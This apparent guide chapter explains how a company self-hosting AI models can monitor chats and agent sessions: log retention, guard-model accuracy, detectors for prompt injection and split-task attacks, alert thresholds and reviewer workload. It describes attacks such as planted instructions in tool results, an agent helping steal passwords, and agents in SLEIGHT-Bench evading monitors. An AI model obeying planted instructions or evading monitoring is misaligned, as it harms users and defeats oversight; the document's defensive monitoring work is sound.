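The rule that people may read only flagged text needs one exception, a small random sample of unflagged requests, because the operator can't estimate recall without it. Even a small sample can intrude more than its size suggests. If reviewers read 100 of the 50,000 daily requests, each request has a 0.2% chance of being read. An employee who sends 15 chat requests a day sends 300 in 20 working days, so there is about a 45% chance that reviewers will read at least one of them.

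1 − 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

Almost half of these employees would have at least one request read each month. Sampling 10 requests a day would lower the share to about 6%, but the operator would take longer to learn what it is missing. In either case, the software should hide the sender's name, and the notice to staff should mention the sample.

### A schedule for the company of 2,000

Different parts of the log lose their value at different speeds, so a single retention period would be too long for some and too short for others. Most of the private text is in the chats, and people usually notice a problem with a chat answer within days. An agent's mistake can stay hidden for longer. If an agent deletes 400 customer records, the company may not notice until it sends out quarterly invoices.

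Records that leave out the text of prompts and responses, such as times, accounts and detector scores, reveal less and remain useful for longer. Rapid7 examined open Ollama servers in November and found traces that strangers had left on some of them in June. An operator who kept records for only 30 days could not have found out how such an intrusion began.

| Record | How long to keep it | Who can read it |
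|---|---|---|
| Full text of chats | 30 days | Reviewers, for flagged sessions and the random sample |
| Chats with a mildly suspicious score | 90 days | Reviewers, if the case grows |
| Full agent traces | 90 days | Reviewers, and engineers who get approval to investigate a fault |
| Times, accounts, model versions and detector scores, without text | 12 months, with codes in place of names after 90 days | The security team |
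| Hiring tool logs, including text | At least 6 months | Reviewers with clearance for personnel files |
| Flagged cases that turned out to be harmless | The text for its normal period, the decision for 12 months | The review team |
| Confirmed abuse and serious incidents | Until any dispute ends, plus 1 year | The people handling the case |
| Records of reviewers' access | 2 years, or as long as the case file if that is longer | The data protection officer and auditors |

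These periods are starting points for a company with no special legal duties. A bank or a hospital may have to keep some records for years, and a works council may insist on less than 12 months for data about individual employees.

The 90-day rule for mildly suspicious chats is meant to catch people like the employee who sends one such request every 12 days. No single request would reach the threshold for review, but the company would still have the text of at least seven when the pattern emerged. If 1% of the 30,000 daily chat requests received a mildly suspicious score, at 20,000 bytes each, 90 days of them would take up 0.54 GB. The rule fails if the detector gives the requests a normal score. If the company installed a better detector six months later, it couldn't run it on text it had already deleted.

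Apart from these suspicious chats and the hiring tool's logs, the company would keep 30 days of chats, at 0.6 GB a day, and 90 days of agent traces, at 0.2 GB a day.

30 × 0.6 GB + 90 × 0.2 GB = 36 GB

Keeping all text for a year would take about 290 GB. Under the schedule, a thief who broke into both the log and the key server would get about an eighth of that. The records without text would add another 37 GB.

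After 90 days, the remaining records identify each employee by a code, and the data protection officer keeps the list that matches codes to names. A detector can still flag a code that has produced suspicious scores for months. The security team has to explain why it needs the name before anyone learns whose code it is.

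## Detecting abuse in requests, agent sessions and groups of accounts

The company of 2,000 can now run detectors on requests as they pass through the gateway, and on the logs afterwards. Some abuse is obvious from a single request, such as one for working ransomware. But an agent may steal a customer database in 12 steps that each look like office work, and a fraud that uses stolen logins may involve a dozen accounts that each send one or two harmless-looking requests. A detector needs a different part of the log in each case, and a detector that does well on single requests can fail on agent sessions.

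### How a guard model scores a request

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The gateway sends it a policy that lists what counts as unsafe, along with either the user's request alone or both the request and the answer. If the guard model receives the answer too, it can distinguish harmful requests that the monitored model fulfilled from those it refused.

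Most guards reply with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The inference server can also report the probability of each word, which the operator can turn into a score. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, did this for Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4.

score = P(unsafe) ÷ (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A score is more useful than a word because the operator can send a case that scores 0.95 straight to a reviewer and keep one that scores 0.4 on file in case the same employee produces more like it.

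### Comparing downloadable guard models

Guard models differ most in whose rules they apply. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text, according to *AprielGuard* (2025). It comes with its own list of harms. *TRACE* (2026), which compares guard models, lists it as unable to use custom categories, but Pramod and colleagues replaced the list through the model's prompt template.

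Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also has fixed categories. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third verdict, "controversial", which a strict operator can treat as unsafe and a lenient one as safe. The model comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and supports 119 languages and dialects. A separate version classifies each token as the main model generates it, so the gateway can stop an answer partway through.

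OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 or 120 billion parameters, applies the operator's own policy instead of a built-in one. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy is supplied by the operator when running the model, who can therefore change a rule without retraining. This is useful for rules that no general list of harms contains, such as a ban on pasting unpublished financial results into the chat. The model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which takes more time but gives a reviewer an explanation to check.

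Some newer guards are smaller. According to *TRACE*, YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026 with 0.6 or 8 billion parameters, accepts custom categories and explains its verdicts. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, has 3 billion parameters and classifies text and images.

A guard's size determines how much memory it needs. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest Qwen3Guard takes up 1.2 GB and Llama Guard 4 takes up 24 GB. Speed also depends on how much text the guard writes. *GLiGuard* (2026) found in tests that Google's ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, was faster than the much smaller Qwen3Guard models because it answers with a single yes or no. The paper reports that its own guard, GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters, responds up to 16.6 times faster than guards built on language models.

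Accuracy tests usually report F1, which combines precision and recall.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A guard with 80% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 80, while one with 100% precision but 50% recall has an F1 of 67. *RealGuard* (2026), from the makers of a competing guard, reports that Llama Guard 4 caught only 53% of harmful answers and had an average F1 of 64.4 on them. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 81.3 in strict mode, and the smallest, with less than a tenth of the parameters, scored 79.2. Pramod and colleagues also cite a comparison of 14 open guards that found no relation between size and recall. A company that needs a first check on English text therefore has little reason to start with a large guard.

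### Following a written policy

A guard model that accepts any policy may still apply it incorrectly. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which the models received several policies at once, and a case counted as correct only if the verdict on every policy matched the reference answer. The larger model got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI's much bigger GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, got 43.2%.

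Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, ran an outside test with longer policies. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The simplest policies averaged 16 independent rules. The next level had 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions, and the hardest had 33 rules written in invented terms. The model being tested had to name every rule that the conversation broke.

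The larger gpt-oss-safeguard named exactly the right rules in 38.6% of conversations at the simplest level, 2.0% at the next and 0.2% at the hardest. GPT-5.5 did so in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. Most operators don't need an exact list, since one correctly identified violation is enough to open a case. But the guard also made many errors on a more lenient measure. When the policy had exceptions, 52% of the rules marked as broken by either the guard or the answer key were marked by only one of them.

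The guard did much better when Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time and put the related exceptions next to the rule. Disagreement on the policies with exceptions dropped to 14%, and the share of exact lists rose to 42.3%. If the company of 2,000 bans phishing emails except in exercises its security team has approved, it should give the guard that rule and its exception in a separate query instead of pasting in the whole staff handbook.

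With 29 rules, though, checking all 30,000 daily chat requests would take 870,000 queries. A small guard could check every request first and pass on only the suspicious ones. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard of this kind with 0.8 billion parameters and, by its makers' figures, 90.5% recall and a 4.3% false-positive rate. At that rate, it would flag about 1,290 of the company's harmless chat requests a day, and the larger guard would need roughly 37,000 queries to check them.

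Abuse that the small guard misses never reaches the larger one. A small guard with fixed categories would also let through most breaches of the company's own rules, such as the ban on pasting in unpublished results. The company could have the larger guard check every request against two or three of these rules, which would add 60,000 or 90,000 queries a day.

HaloGuard's makers also report a precision of 91.8%, but this figure would not hold at the company. Together with the other two figures, it implies that about a third of the test prompts were harmful. If 10 of the company's 30,000 daily chat requests were abusive, the guard would flag roughly 1,300 requests, of which nine would be abusive, a precision of 0.7%. F1 has the same weakness because it includes precision. Operators can use it to choose between guards tested on the same data, but not to predict how many false alarms reviewers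 will get.

### Languages other than English

Guard models can lose much of their accuracy outside English. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) started with questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers and other professionals in six African countries wrote to provoke harmful answers. They used language models to turn the questions into local policies and into conversations that followed or broke those policies, then translated both into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores from their test and details of each guard from *TRACE*.

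| Guard model | Custom policy | Explains its verdict | All in English | English policy, African-language conversation | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | No | No | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | No | No | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | Yes | Yes | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion) | Yes | Yes | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

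The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than the smaller one in every setting. Both did better with an English policy than with a translated one, so a company whose staff write in Swahili should probably keep its policy in English. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard scored low partly because the right verdict depended on local rules that they are not built to apply. The test conversations were machine translations, and native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages.

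An operator may not need a specialized guard model. gpt-oss-20b, which has no extra training as a guard, came within four points of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard in all three settings. A company that already runs such a model could give it a policy and use it as a detector.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores for more widely used languages on a multilingual set of prompts. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 92.1 in English, 90.6 in Chinese and 88.9 in Spanish, but 75.3 in Indonesian. Llama Guard 4 scores 37.6 in English and averages 41.7 across all languages, so language does not explain its low scores.

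### The Oxford benchmark for agent sessions

An agent session contains text from more sources than a chat does. Besides the user's instructions, the model reads emails, web pages and tool results, any of which may contain instructions of their own. Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested detectors against two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into parts that look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user.

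Their benchmark contains about 6,200 traces:

- 1,165 sessions made up of small requests. In 582 of them, three to thirteen requests add up to something harmful. The other 583 are harmless.
- 582 versions of the harmful sessions with unrelated, harmless requests in between.
- 1,644 versions in which the agent refuses partway through.
- 2,828 sessions in which a tool result contains a planted instruction. The agent obeys it in 1,881 sessions and ignores it in 947.

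Pramod and colleagues tested 17 detector configurations. Fourteen were prompts specifying what a general-purpose model should read and judge. The other three used guard models: Llama Guard 4 with its own categories, Llama Guard 4 with the benchmark's categories, and Qwen3Guard. Each detector gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10 as a session grew.

The main measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Unlike precision, AUC doesn't depend on how common abuse is.

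The table shows results for the detectors running on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, and for two of the guard configurations. Recall is the highest each detector reached with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. The last column for each attack shows the share of harmful sessions in which the first alarm came at the right time.

| What the detector judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: recall | Split tasks: on time | Planted instructions: AUC | Planted instructions: recall | Planted instructions: on time |
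|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.90 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.92 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The overall intent of the whole session | 0.96 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.52 | No usable threshold | – |
| The agent's latest action, in the context of the session | 0.95 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotes that a first query picked out | 0.95 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90.0% |
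| Llama Guard 4 with the benchmark's categories | 0.93 | 89.5% | 45.9% | 0.80 | 52.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.90 | 69.3% | 26.8% | 0.63 | 24.2% | 21.3% |

For split tasks, the two guard rows leave out the sessions with harmless requests in between. The other detectors' recall was only 1 to 5 percentage points lower on those sessions.

### Judging actions instead of content

The detector that judged overall intent was the best at recognising split tasks, with an AUC of 0.96, but its AUC fell to 0.52 on planted instructions. In that part of the benchmark, harmless and harmful sessions all contain a planted instruction and differ only in whether the agent obeyed it, so a detector that reacts to alarming text will find it in both. The intent detector gave its highest score to 63% of the harmless sessions, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%.

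Pramod and colleagues gave the same model the same text but asked it to rate the agent's latest action. The AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.985 on planted instructions and fell by less than 0.01 on split tasks. An operator who has already written a detector prompt can make this change in a few minutes.

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard also did worse on planted instructions. Their categories describe harmful content, and none covers an agent that forwards an invoice because of an instruction in an email. Replacing Llama Guard's categories raised its AUC on split tasks from 0.913 to 0.928 but made no difference to its detection of planted instructions. The experiments predate some newer guards designed for agent sessions, but Pramod and colleagues cite another benchmark, TraceSafe-Bench, in which general-purpose models did better than specialised guards on sessions with tool calls.

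An operator may still want to know about planted instructions that an agent ignored, because the next agent to read the same email might follow them. A small separate detector, such as Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters), can look for them in tool results. When it raises an alert, someone should remove the email or block its sender, not question the employee who ran the agent.

### The harm window

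An alarm raised after an agent has sent data out of the company can help the investigation but cannot bring the data back, while raising alarms at the first odd word would stop many harmless sessions. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window for each harmful session and count the first alarm as on time only if it falls inside that window. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the attacker's overall goal.

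In one session of 72 messages, an agent helped steal passwords. It drafted a deceptive email at message 14, said at message 25 that it would send the email, and passed the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm would have been useful between messages 25 and 68. At message 1 there was no evidence to justify one, and by message 71 the theft had already happened.

The best detector flagged 93% of the split tasks at some point, but its first alarm fell inside the window in only half of them. Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early. Pramod and colleagues looked at 21 of them. Eighteen flagged preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or looking for someone's login details. Two flagged steps already harmful in themselves, so the label was a little late, and one had no good reason. Many early alarms would therefore be useful to a reviewer, even though the benchmark counts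 them as failures. They would be a bigger problem if each one automatically stopped the session.

The timing results are also somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues picked each detector's best threshold using the same harmless sessions on which they measured its false alarms, which an operator can't do with future traffic. When they fixed the threshold beforehand, the share of alarms that came on time fell from 49.5% to 37.8% for the detector that used quotes, and from 43.3% to 21.4% for the one that judged the latest action. Results for planted instructions barely changed.

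With planted instructions, half of the windows were no longer than two messages. The agent announced what it was about to do, then did it. That is too little time for a reviewer to open a case, so software has to hold the tool call until the detector has scored the announcement, at least for actions that can't be undone.

The detectors also flagged sessions where the agent refused and so did nothing harmful. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, detectors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of sessions on most models, always because of something earlier in the session. The detector that judged overall intent reacted to the refusal itself. On most models, it gave a message declining to help with fraud a score of at least 8 out of 10.

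The benchmark counts these as false alarms because the agent did no harm, but an operator may still learn something about the user from them. An employee whose agent refuses once to help with fraud may have phrased a request badly, but five such refusals in a week justify a closer look at the employee. The operator could let these sessions continue without an alert and add them to the employee's long-term score.

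### Running these detectors on the company's own servers

These results are relevant to self-hosting because Pramod and colleagues ran eight of the ten general-purpose models themselves, each on a single graphics processor with vLLM. The other two, hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, did no better overall.

Larger models were better at spotting planted instructions in time. Among four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the share of on-time alarms rose from 26% with 2 billion parameters to 59% with 4 billion, 77% with 9 billion and 94% with 27 billion. Split tasks were easier to recognise, and even the smallest version detected them with an AUC of at least 0.90.

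Asking the model to reason at length before scoring greatly increased its output, with little or no gain in AUC. On Gemma 4, reasoning took 49 to 80 times as much output and raised the AUC on split tasks by 0.01 to 0.04. On Qwen3.6, it took 38 to 113 times as much and slightly lowered the AUC.

Rereading the whole session at every step takes a lot of computation too. At the company of 2,000, the 20,000 daily agent steps average 50,000 tokens each, so a detector that checked every step would read a billion tokens a day, as many as the agents themselves read. An inference server can avoid some of this work by storing its calculations for text it has already processed. The company could also run the full check only before tool calls that delete, send or pay for something. If an average session has two of these, the detector would read about 50 million tokens a day.

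A misconfigured detector can appear to be working. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 wrote so much reasoning that it reached its output limit before giving a score, and the software recorded the lowest score each time. One detector's AUC dropped from 0.967 to 0.500 without an error message. The number of distinct scores also fell, from 303 to 10, which revealed the fault. An operator can check this number every day without knowing which sessions were harmful.

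The evidence has several weak points. The tasks and planted instructions came from earlier benchmarks, and the sessions with planted instructions began with recordings of real agents in a test environment. Gemma 4 wrote everything else, including the tool results, and no tool ever ran. It had information about which sessions were harmful and which were harmless when it wrote them, so its text may contain clues that real sessions lack. A language model labelled the point where each split task's harm window opened. When another model relabelled 40 of these sessions, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them.

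The attackers in the benchmark also did not try to avoid the detectors. Pramod and colleagues contrast their results with those on SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent itself tries to go unnoticed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten attempts.

Even the 10% false-positive rate in the Oxford test may be too high for the company. With 500 agent sessions a day, it would mean about 50 false alarms a day. A 2% rate would mean about 10, but most of the main detectors on Gemma 4 had no threshold that achieved that rate. The next section covers how to choose a threshold.

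### Scoring one user over several weeks

The detectors described so far each examine one request or one session. To catch misuse spread across many requests or sessions, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards analyse traffic over a rolling window, a period of fixed length that always ends at the present.

An operator can start by counting each employee's suspicious scores. Suppose a guard gives a mildly suspicious score to 1% of harmless requests. An employee who sends 300 harmless chat requests a month will get about three of these scores on average, and has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting ten or more. In a company of 2,000 such employees, about two would reach ten in a month, which is few enough for a person to check.

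The calculation assumes that everyone does similar work. Lawyers who handle harassment cases and security staff who test the filter may exceed ten every month. The operator should compare people with colleagues in the same job, or with their own earlier months. However, abuse that began before monitoring did will look normal when compared with earlier months.

Counting suspicious requests also misses patient abusers, such as an employee who sends one every 12 days. Over 90 days, an average colleague sends nine or ten requests that look suspicious by chance, more than this employee sends. The employee's requests reveal abuse because they fit a common purpose. One might ask how the finance department approves payments, another for a letter in a supplier's style, and a third for wording that discourages the recipient from phoning to check.

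A language model can read an employee's mildly suspicious requests together and score them as a group. With ten requests per employee and 5,000 tokens per request, one pass over all 2,000 employees takes 100 million tokens, two-thirds of a day's chat traffic, so the company could do it once a week. The Oxford results suggest also giving the detector the answers the employee received, and asking it what the employee obtained rather than how alarming the requests sound.

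Agent sessions should count toward the same score, under the employee who started them. If one agent hands parts of a task to several others, each of their traces may look harmless. Pramod and colleagues recommend watching the first agent's trace, because it contains every part of the task.

### Finding similar requests from different accounts

Software can group requests by meaning to find one person behind several accounts, or several people working together. This grouping is called clustering, and it takes four steps.

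1. An embedding model, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, processes each request. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words.
2. The software compares the lists and puts requests that are close together into the same cluster.
3. For each cluster, it counts the accounts and the requests, and checks how fast the cluster is growing and what scores its members received.
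4. It passes unusual clusters to a detector or a reviewer.

Most large clusters of similar requests will be harmless, such as hundreds of employees asking for meeting summaries. A more interesting cluster might contain 11 accounts that each asked, within a week, for a letter telling a customer about new bank details. If all 11 belong to the finance department, the company has probably changed its bank, but if they belong to people in different departments who have never sent such letters, someone may be using their logins for fraud.

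Clusters can also reveal agent faults. If 40 sessions in different departments all end with an agent deleting a folder that nobody mentioned, the cause is more likely to be a faulty instruction or update than dishonesty by 40 employees. Pramod and colleagues mention Meerkat, a system that searches many traces at once because some failures are visible only across many traces. Their own benchmark covers single sessions, so its accuracy figures don't apply to clusters.

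Someone who obtains the lists of numbers can sometimes reconstruct much of the text behind them, so the lists should have the same encryption as the text and expire at the same time.

### Signs of stolen credentials

Anthropic names stolen or leaked credentials among the things its software looks for in a rolling window. The usage records described earlier, such as unusual hours and unfamiliar networks, provide some of the signs. The content of the requests adds others:

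- The subject changes abruptly. An accountant's login has produced questions about invoices for months, then produces 60 questions about network administration in one night.
- The language or style of writing changes, perhaps from short notes in German to long, formatted instructions in English.
- The user asks about things the account holder should know, such as the company's name, the account's permissions or which tools are available.
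- Several accounts start sending requests from the same new cluster within a few hours.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. People change jobs, paste in prompts from colleagues and ask for help with a neighbour's project. A combination is much stronger evidence of theft, especially when a new subject and a new device appear on the same evening. The quickest check is to phone the account holder, which also avoids the risk that an email or chat message reaches the thief instead.

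The comparison is easier for an agent's key because most agents do the same work every day. If an agent that sorts support tickets starts asking for program code, somebody has either changed its instructions or taken its key. Even a simple rule that flags requests outside each agent's usual subjects and tools would catch this.

### What other organisations can see

A provider can see the same attack on several customers, and it also has many more examples to learn from. Suppose the company of 2,000 confirms five cases of serious abuse in a year, and its detector had flagged four of them. The measured recall is 80%, but with so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 28% and 99%. A provider that caught 4,000 of 5,000 similar cases would know its recall to within about one percentage point. Both calculations assume that investigators found the missed cases some other way.

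Providers may lose part of this advantage under designs such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which their staff can't open flagged transcripts. If two banks receive the same unusual request, they may then have to tell each other about it.

Security teams already share technical details of attacks, such as internet addresses, domain names and hashes of malicious files, and an operator can search its own records for them. Hashes work poorly for prompts because changing one word produces a completely different hash. A description of the attack method is more useful, because the operator can add it to the policy of a guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard, or run it through the embedding model to find requests with a similar meaning.

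Shared detectors can replace some of a provider's experience. ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety tools, has a community for models that anyone can download and inspect. According to Ponak, these models include gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and a guardrail for suicide prevention. Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its own training data and moderate its chat product, so a company that downloads it gets some of the benefit of that work.

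Industry groups are another source. Anthropic consulted the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, where members warn each other about attacks, often without naming the victim. A company that joins one should expect to contribute, but it can describe how an attack worked and how it was detected without sharing employees' prompts.

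Shared information often arrives late, and public reports are the slowest. Anthropic's September report describes some operations that Anthropic had stopped up to nine months earlier. A company that first read about them there would have deleted its chats and agent traces from that time. It could still search 12 months of records for the attackers' internet addresses, but not find out what they had asked for. A warning that reaches the company within 30 days, through an industry group or a direct call from another victim, lets it search the full text of the chats and traces.

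## Setting alert thresholds to match the reviewers available

The operator decides how high a detector's score must be to raise an alert. A low threshold catches more abuse but also gives reviewers more harmless requests to read. When abuse is rare, harmless requests take up almost all of the reviewers' time.

Suppose 5 of the 50,000 daily requests at the company of 2,000 are abusive, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert. The table compares two thresholds for the same detector.

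| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Abusive requests flagged per day | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless requests flagged per day | About 500 | About 25 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 11% |
| Review time per day | 42 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |

At the lower threshold, the company would need six people reading alerts for seven hours a day. They would catch one more abusive request a day than one part-time reviewer would at the higher threshold.

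The formula for precision includes prevalence, the share of all requests that are abusive.

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The prevalence here is 5 in 50,000, or 0.0001. With 9,999 harmless requests for every abusive one, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. A detector with perfect recall that flagged 1% of harmless requests would have a precision of only 1%.

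### What the lost recall costs

At the higher threshold, the detector misses two abusive requests a day instead of one. This matters less if the same person keeps trying. If each abusive request has a 60% chance of raising an alert, an employee who sends five has a 99% chance of raising at least one. This calculation assumes the chances are independent, but they often aren't, because a detector that misses one disguised request for malware will probably miss the next four.

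An agent might email the customer database to a stranger only once, and the higher threshold doubles the chance of missing that email, from 20% to 40%.

Extra alerts help only if someone reads them. One full-time reviewer can read 84 alerts in seven hours, a sixth of the 504 that the lower threshold produces. If the reviewer picked alerts at random, those 84 would include an average of 0.7 abusive requests a day. At the higher threshold, the same reviewer could read every alert in a morning and find three abusive requests.

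### Agent detectors when attacks are rare

Published accuracy figures usually come from test sets in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then calculated that if only 2% of sessions contained an attack, one of their own detectors, with an AUC of 0.879, would raise 12 false alerts for every true one.

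The same detector's precision also depended on the type of harmless traffic. It was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. A company whose security team tests malware every day should therefore expect more false alarms than a published average suggests.

*StepShield* (2026) reports a precision of 60% for a language model that looks for rogue agents, with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. In that test, 8.1% of the sessions were rogue. If only 5 of the company's 500 daily agent sessions (1%) were rogue, the same detector would raise about 5 true alerts and 28 false ones a day, a precision of 15%.

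### Alert fatigue

Reviewers who face too many false alerts tend to miss real attacks, a problem known as alert fatigue. Most of the measurements come from security operations centres, where analysts read alerts from a company's whole network. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them and considered 83% false. Vectra AI sells detection software, so it benefits if existing tools seem to work badly. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) gives lower figures for a typical large company: about 17,000 alerts a week, with just over half considered false.

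*Connectedness* cites clinical studies in which between 85% and 99.4% of hospital alarms were invalid. It also describes security analysts learning to ignore whole types of alert that usually have a harmless local explanation. Ignoring them saves time, but an attacker who sets off one of those alerts may go unnoticed.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, suggests tracking the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. At the company of 2,000, that share would be 83% with one full-time reviewer and the lower threshold. A rising share is an early warning that the threshold is too low or the team is too small.

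Comparable figures for AI traffic are scarce. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use sends about 50 agent sessions a week to human reviewers after a second automated stage removes false positives. The company of 2,000 would send its reviewers 140 alerts in a five-day week even at the higher threshold.

### Working back from the hours available

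An operator can base its alert threshold on the time its reviewers have. Three hours a day is enough to review 36 alerts at five minutes each. If the operator reserves eight of those reviews for busy days and samples of unflagged traffic, 28 remain, which matches the number of alerts the higher threshold produces each day.

To find that threshold, the operator runs the detector on ten working days of logged requests without sending any alerts, then sorts the requests by score. The 280th-highest score is the threshold. This method doesn't require knowing which requests were abusive, but it doesn't show how much abuse the detector would catch. To estimate that, the operator should also score some known abusive examples and check how many exceed the threshold.

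The method fails if too many harmless cases get the highest possible score, as happened when the overall-intent detector read sessions with planted instructions.

Detectors are best compared by how much abuse they catch within the same limit on false alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares them this way in a simulated network modelled on Google's. Fixed rules for known attack patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alerts a day. When limited to 100 false alerts a day, the rules found 1% of attacks. A method that added up weak signals about the same person or machine found 49% of attacks with at most ten false alerts a day.

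A threshold that works on one organisation's traffic can fail on another's. When Abbasi and colleagues gave one detector sessions from a new field with unfamiliar tools, its false-positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions brought the rate down to 22–31%. The same adjustment left another detector with a recall of only 12–27%.

The threshold also needs regular checks. In Canale's simulation, one system limited to ten false alerts a day found 62% of attacks, but only 32% when users and traffic were ten times higher. An operator whose traffic grows has to hire reviewers, improve the detector or accept missing more attacks.

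### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

The work left for reviewers also depends on how well a score separates good cases from bad ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI agents that answered questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in each answer. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand without review.

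Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. Chatrath and colleagues chose a threshold for each agent on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. To reach 76% reliability with statistical confidence, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Claude's confidence better predicted whether its answer was right, so fewer correct answers went to review. If the company's 500 daily agent sessions needed review in the same proportions, reviewers would check 48 fewer sessions a day with Claude Sonnet 5, which is four hours less work at five minutes per session.

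Chatrath and colleagues included no clinicians in this calculation and instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. When they lowered that assumption to 80%, the shares rose to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Real reviewers can be inconsistent. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians sorted readings from patients at home by urgency. When they regraded some of their own cases, they gave the same answer 75.8% of the time on average, and pairs of clinicians agreed on 59.7% of cases. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, but an operator should still measure its reviewers' error rate before relying on a figure like 90%.

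### Adding a second automated stage

A second detector, usually a larger and slower model, can read the first detector's alerts and close those it classifies as harmless. In Canale's simulation, language models closed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also closed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks that the first detector had caught.

The table applies those rates to the company of 2,000. In the last row, alerts above the higher threshold go straight to a reviewer, and the second stage reads only those between the two thresholds.

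| Arrangement | Abusive requests that reach a reviewer per day | All alerts to read per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, no second stage | 4 | 504 | 42 hours |
| Higher threshold, no second stage | 3 | 28 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Lower threshold, second stage reads every alert | 2.3–2.8 | About 52 | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Second stage reads only alerts between the thresholds | 3.6–3.7 | About 76 | 6 hours 20 minutes |

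Having the second stage read every alert would be worse than simply raising the threshold, because reviewers would spend more time and see fewer abusive requests. If the second stage read only the middle group, reviewers would see about 0.6 more abusive requests a day than with the higher threshold alone, for four extra hours of work. Canale's rates come from simulated network attacks, so an operator needs to measure its own rates before choosing.

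Canale got much better results by limiting what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts, and the model could close the others only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. False alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The model lost none of the 127 detected attacks, but it lost four in a second set of simulations.

A self-hosting operator may want to run the second stage on its own servers. Canale tested three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, each trained differently. Of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on the model, the three versions missed 15, 4 and none, respectively.

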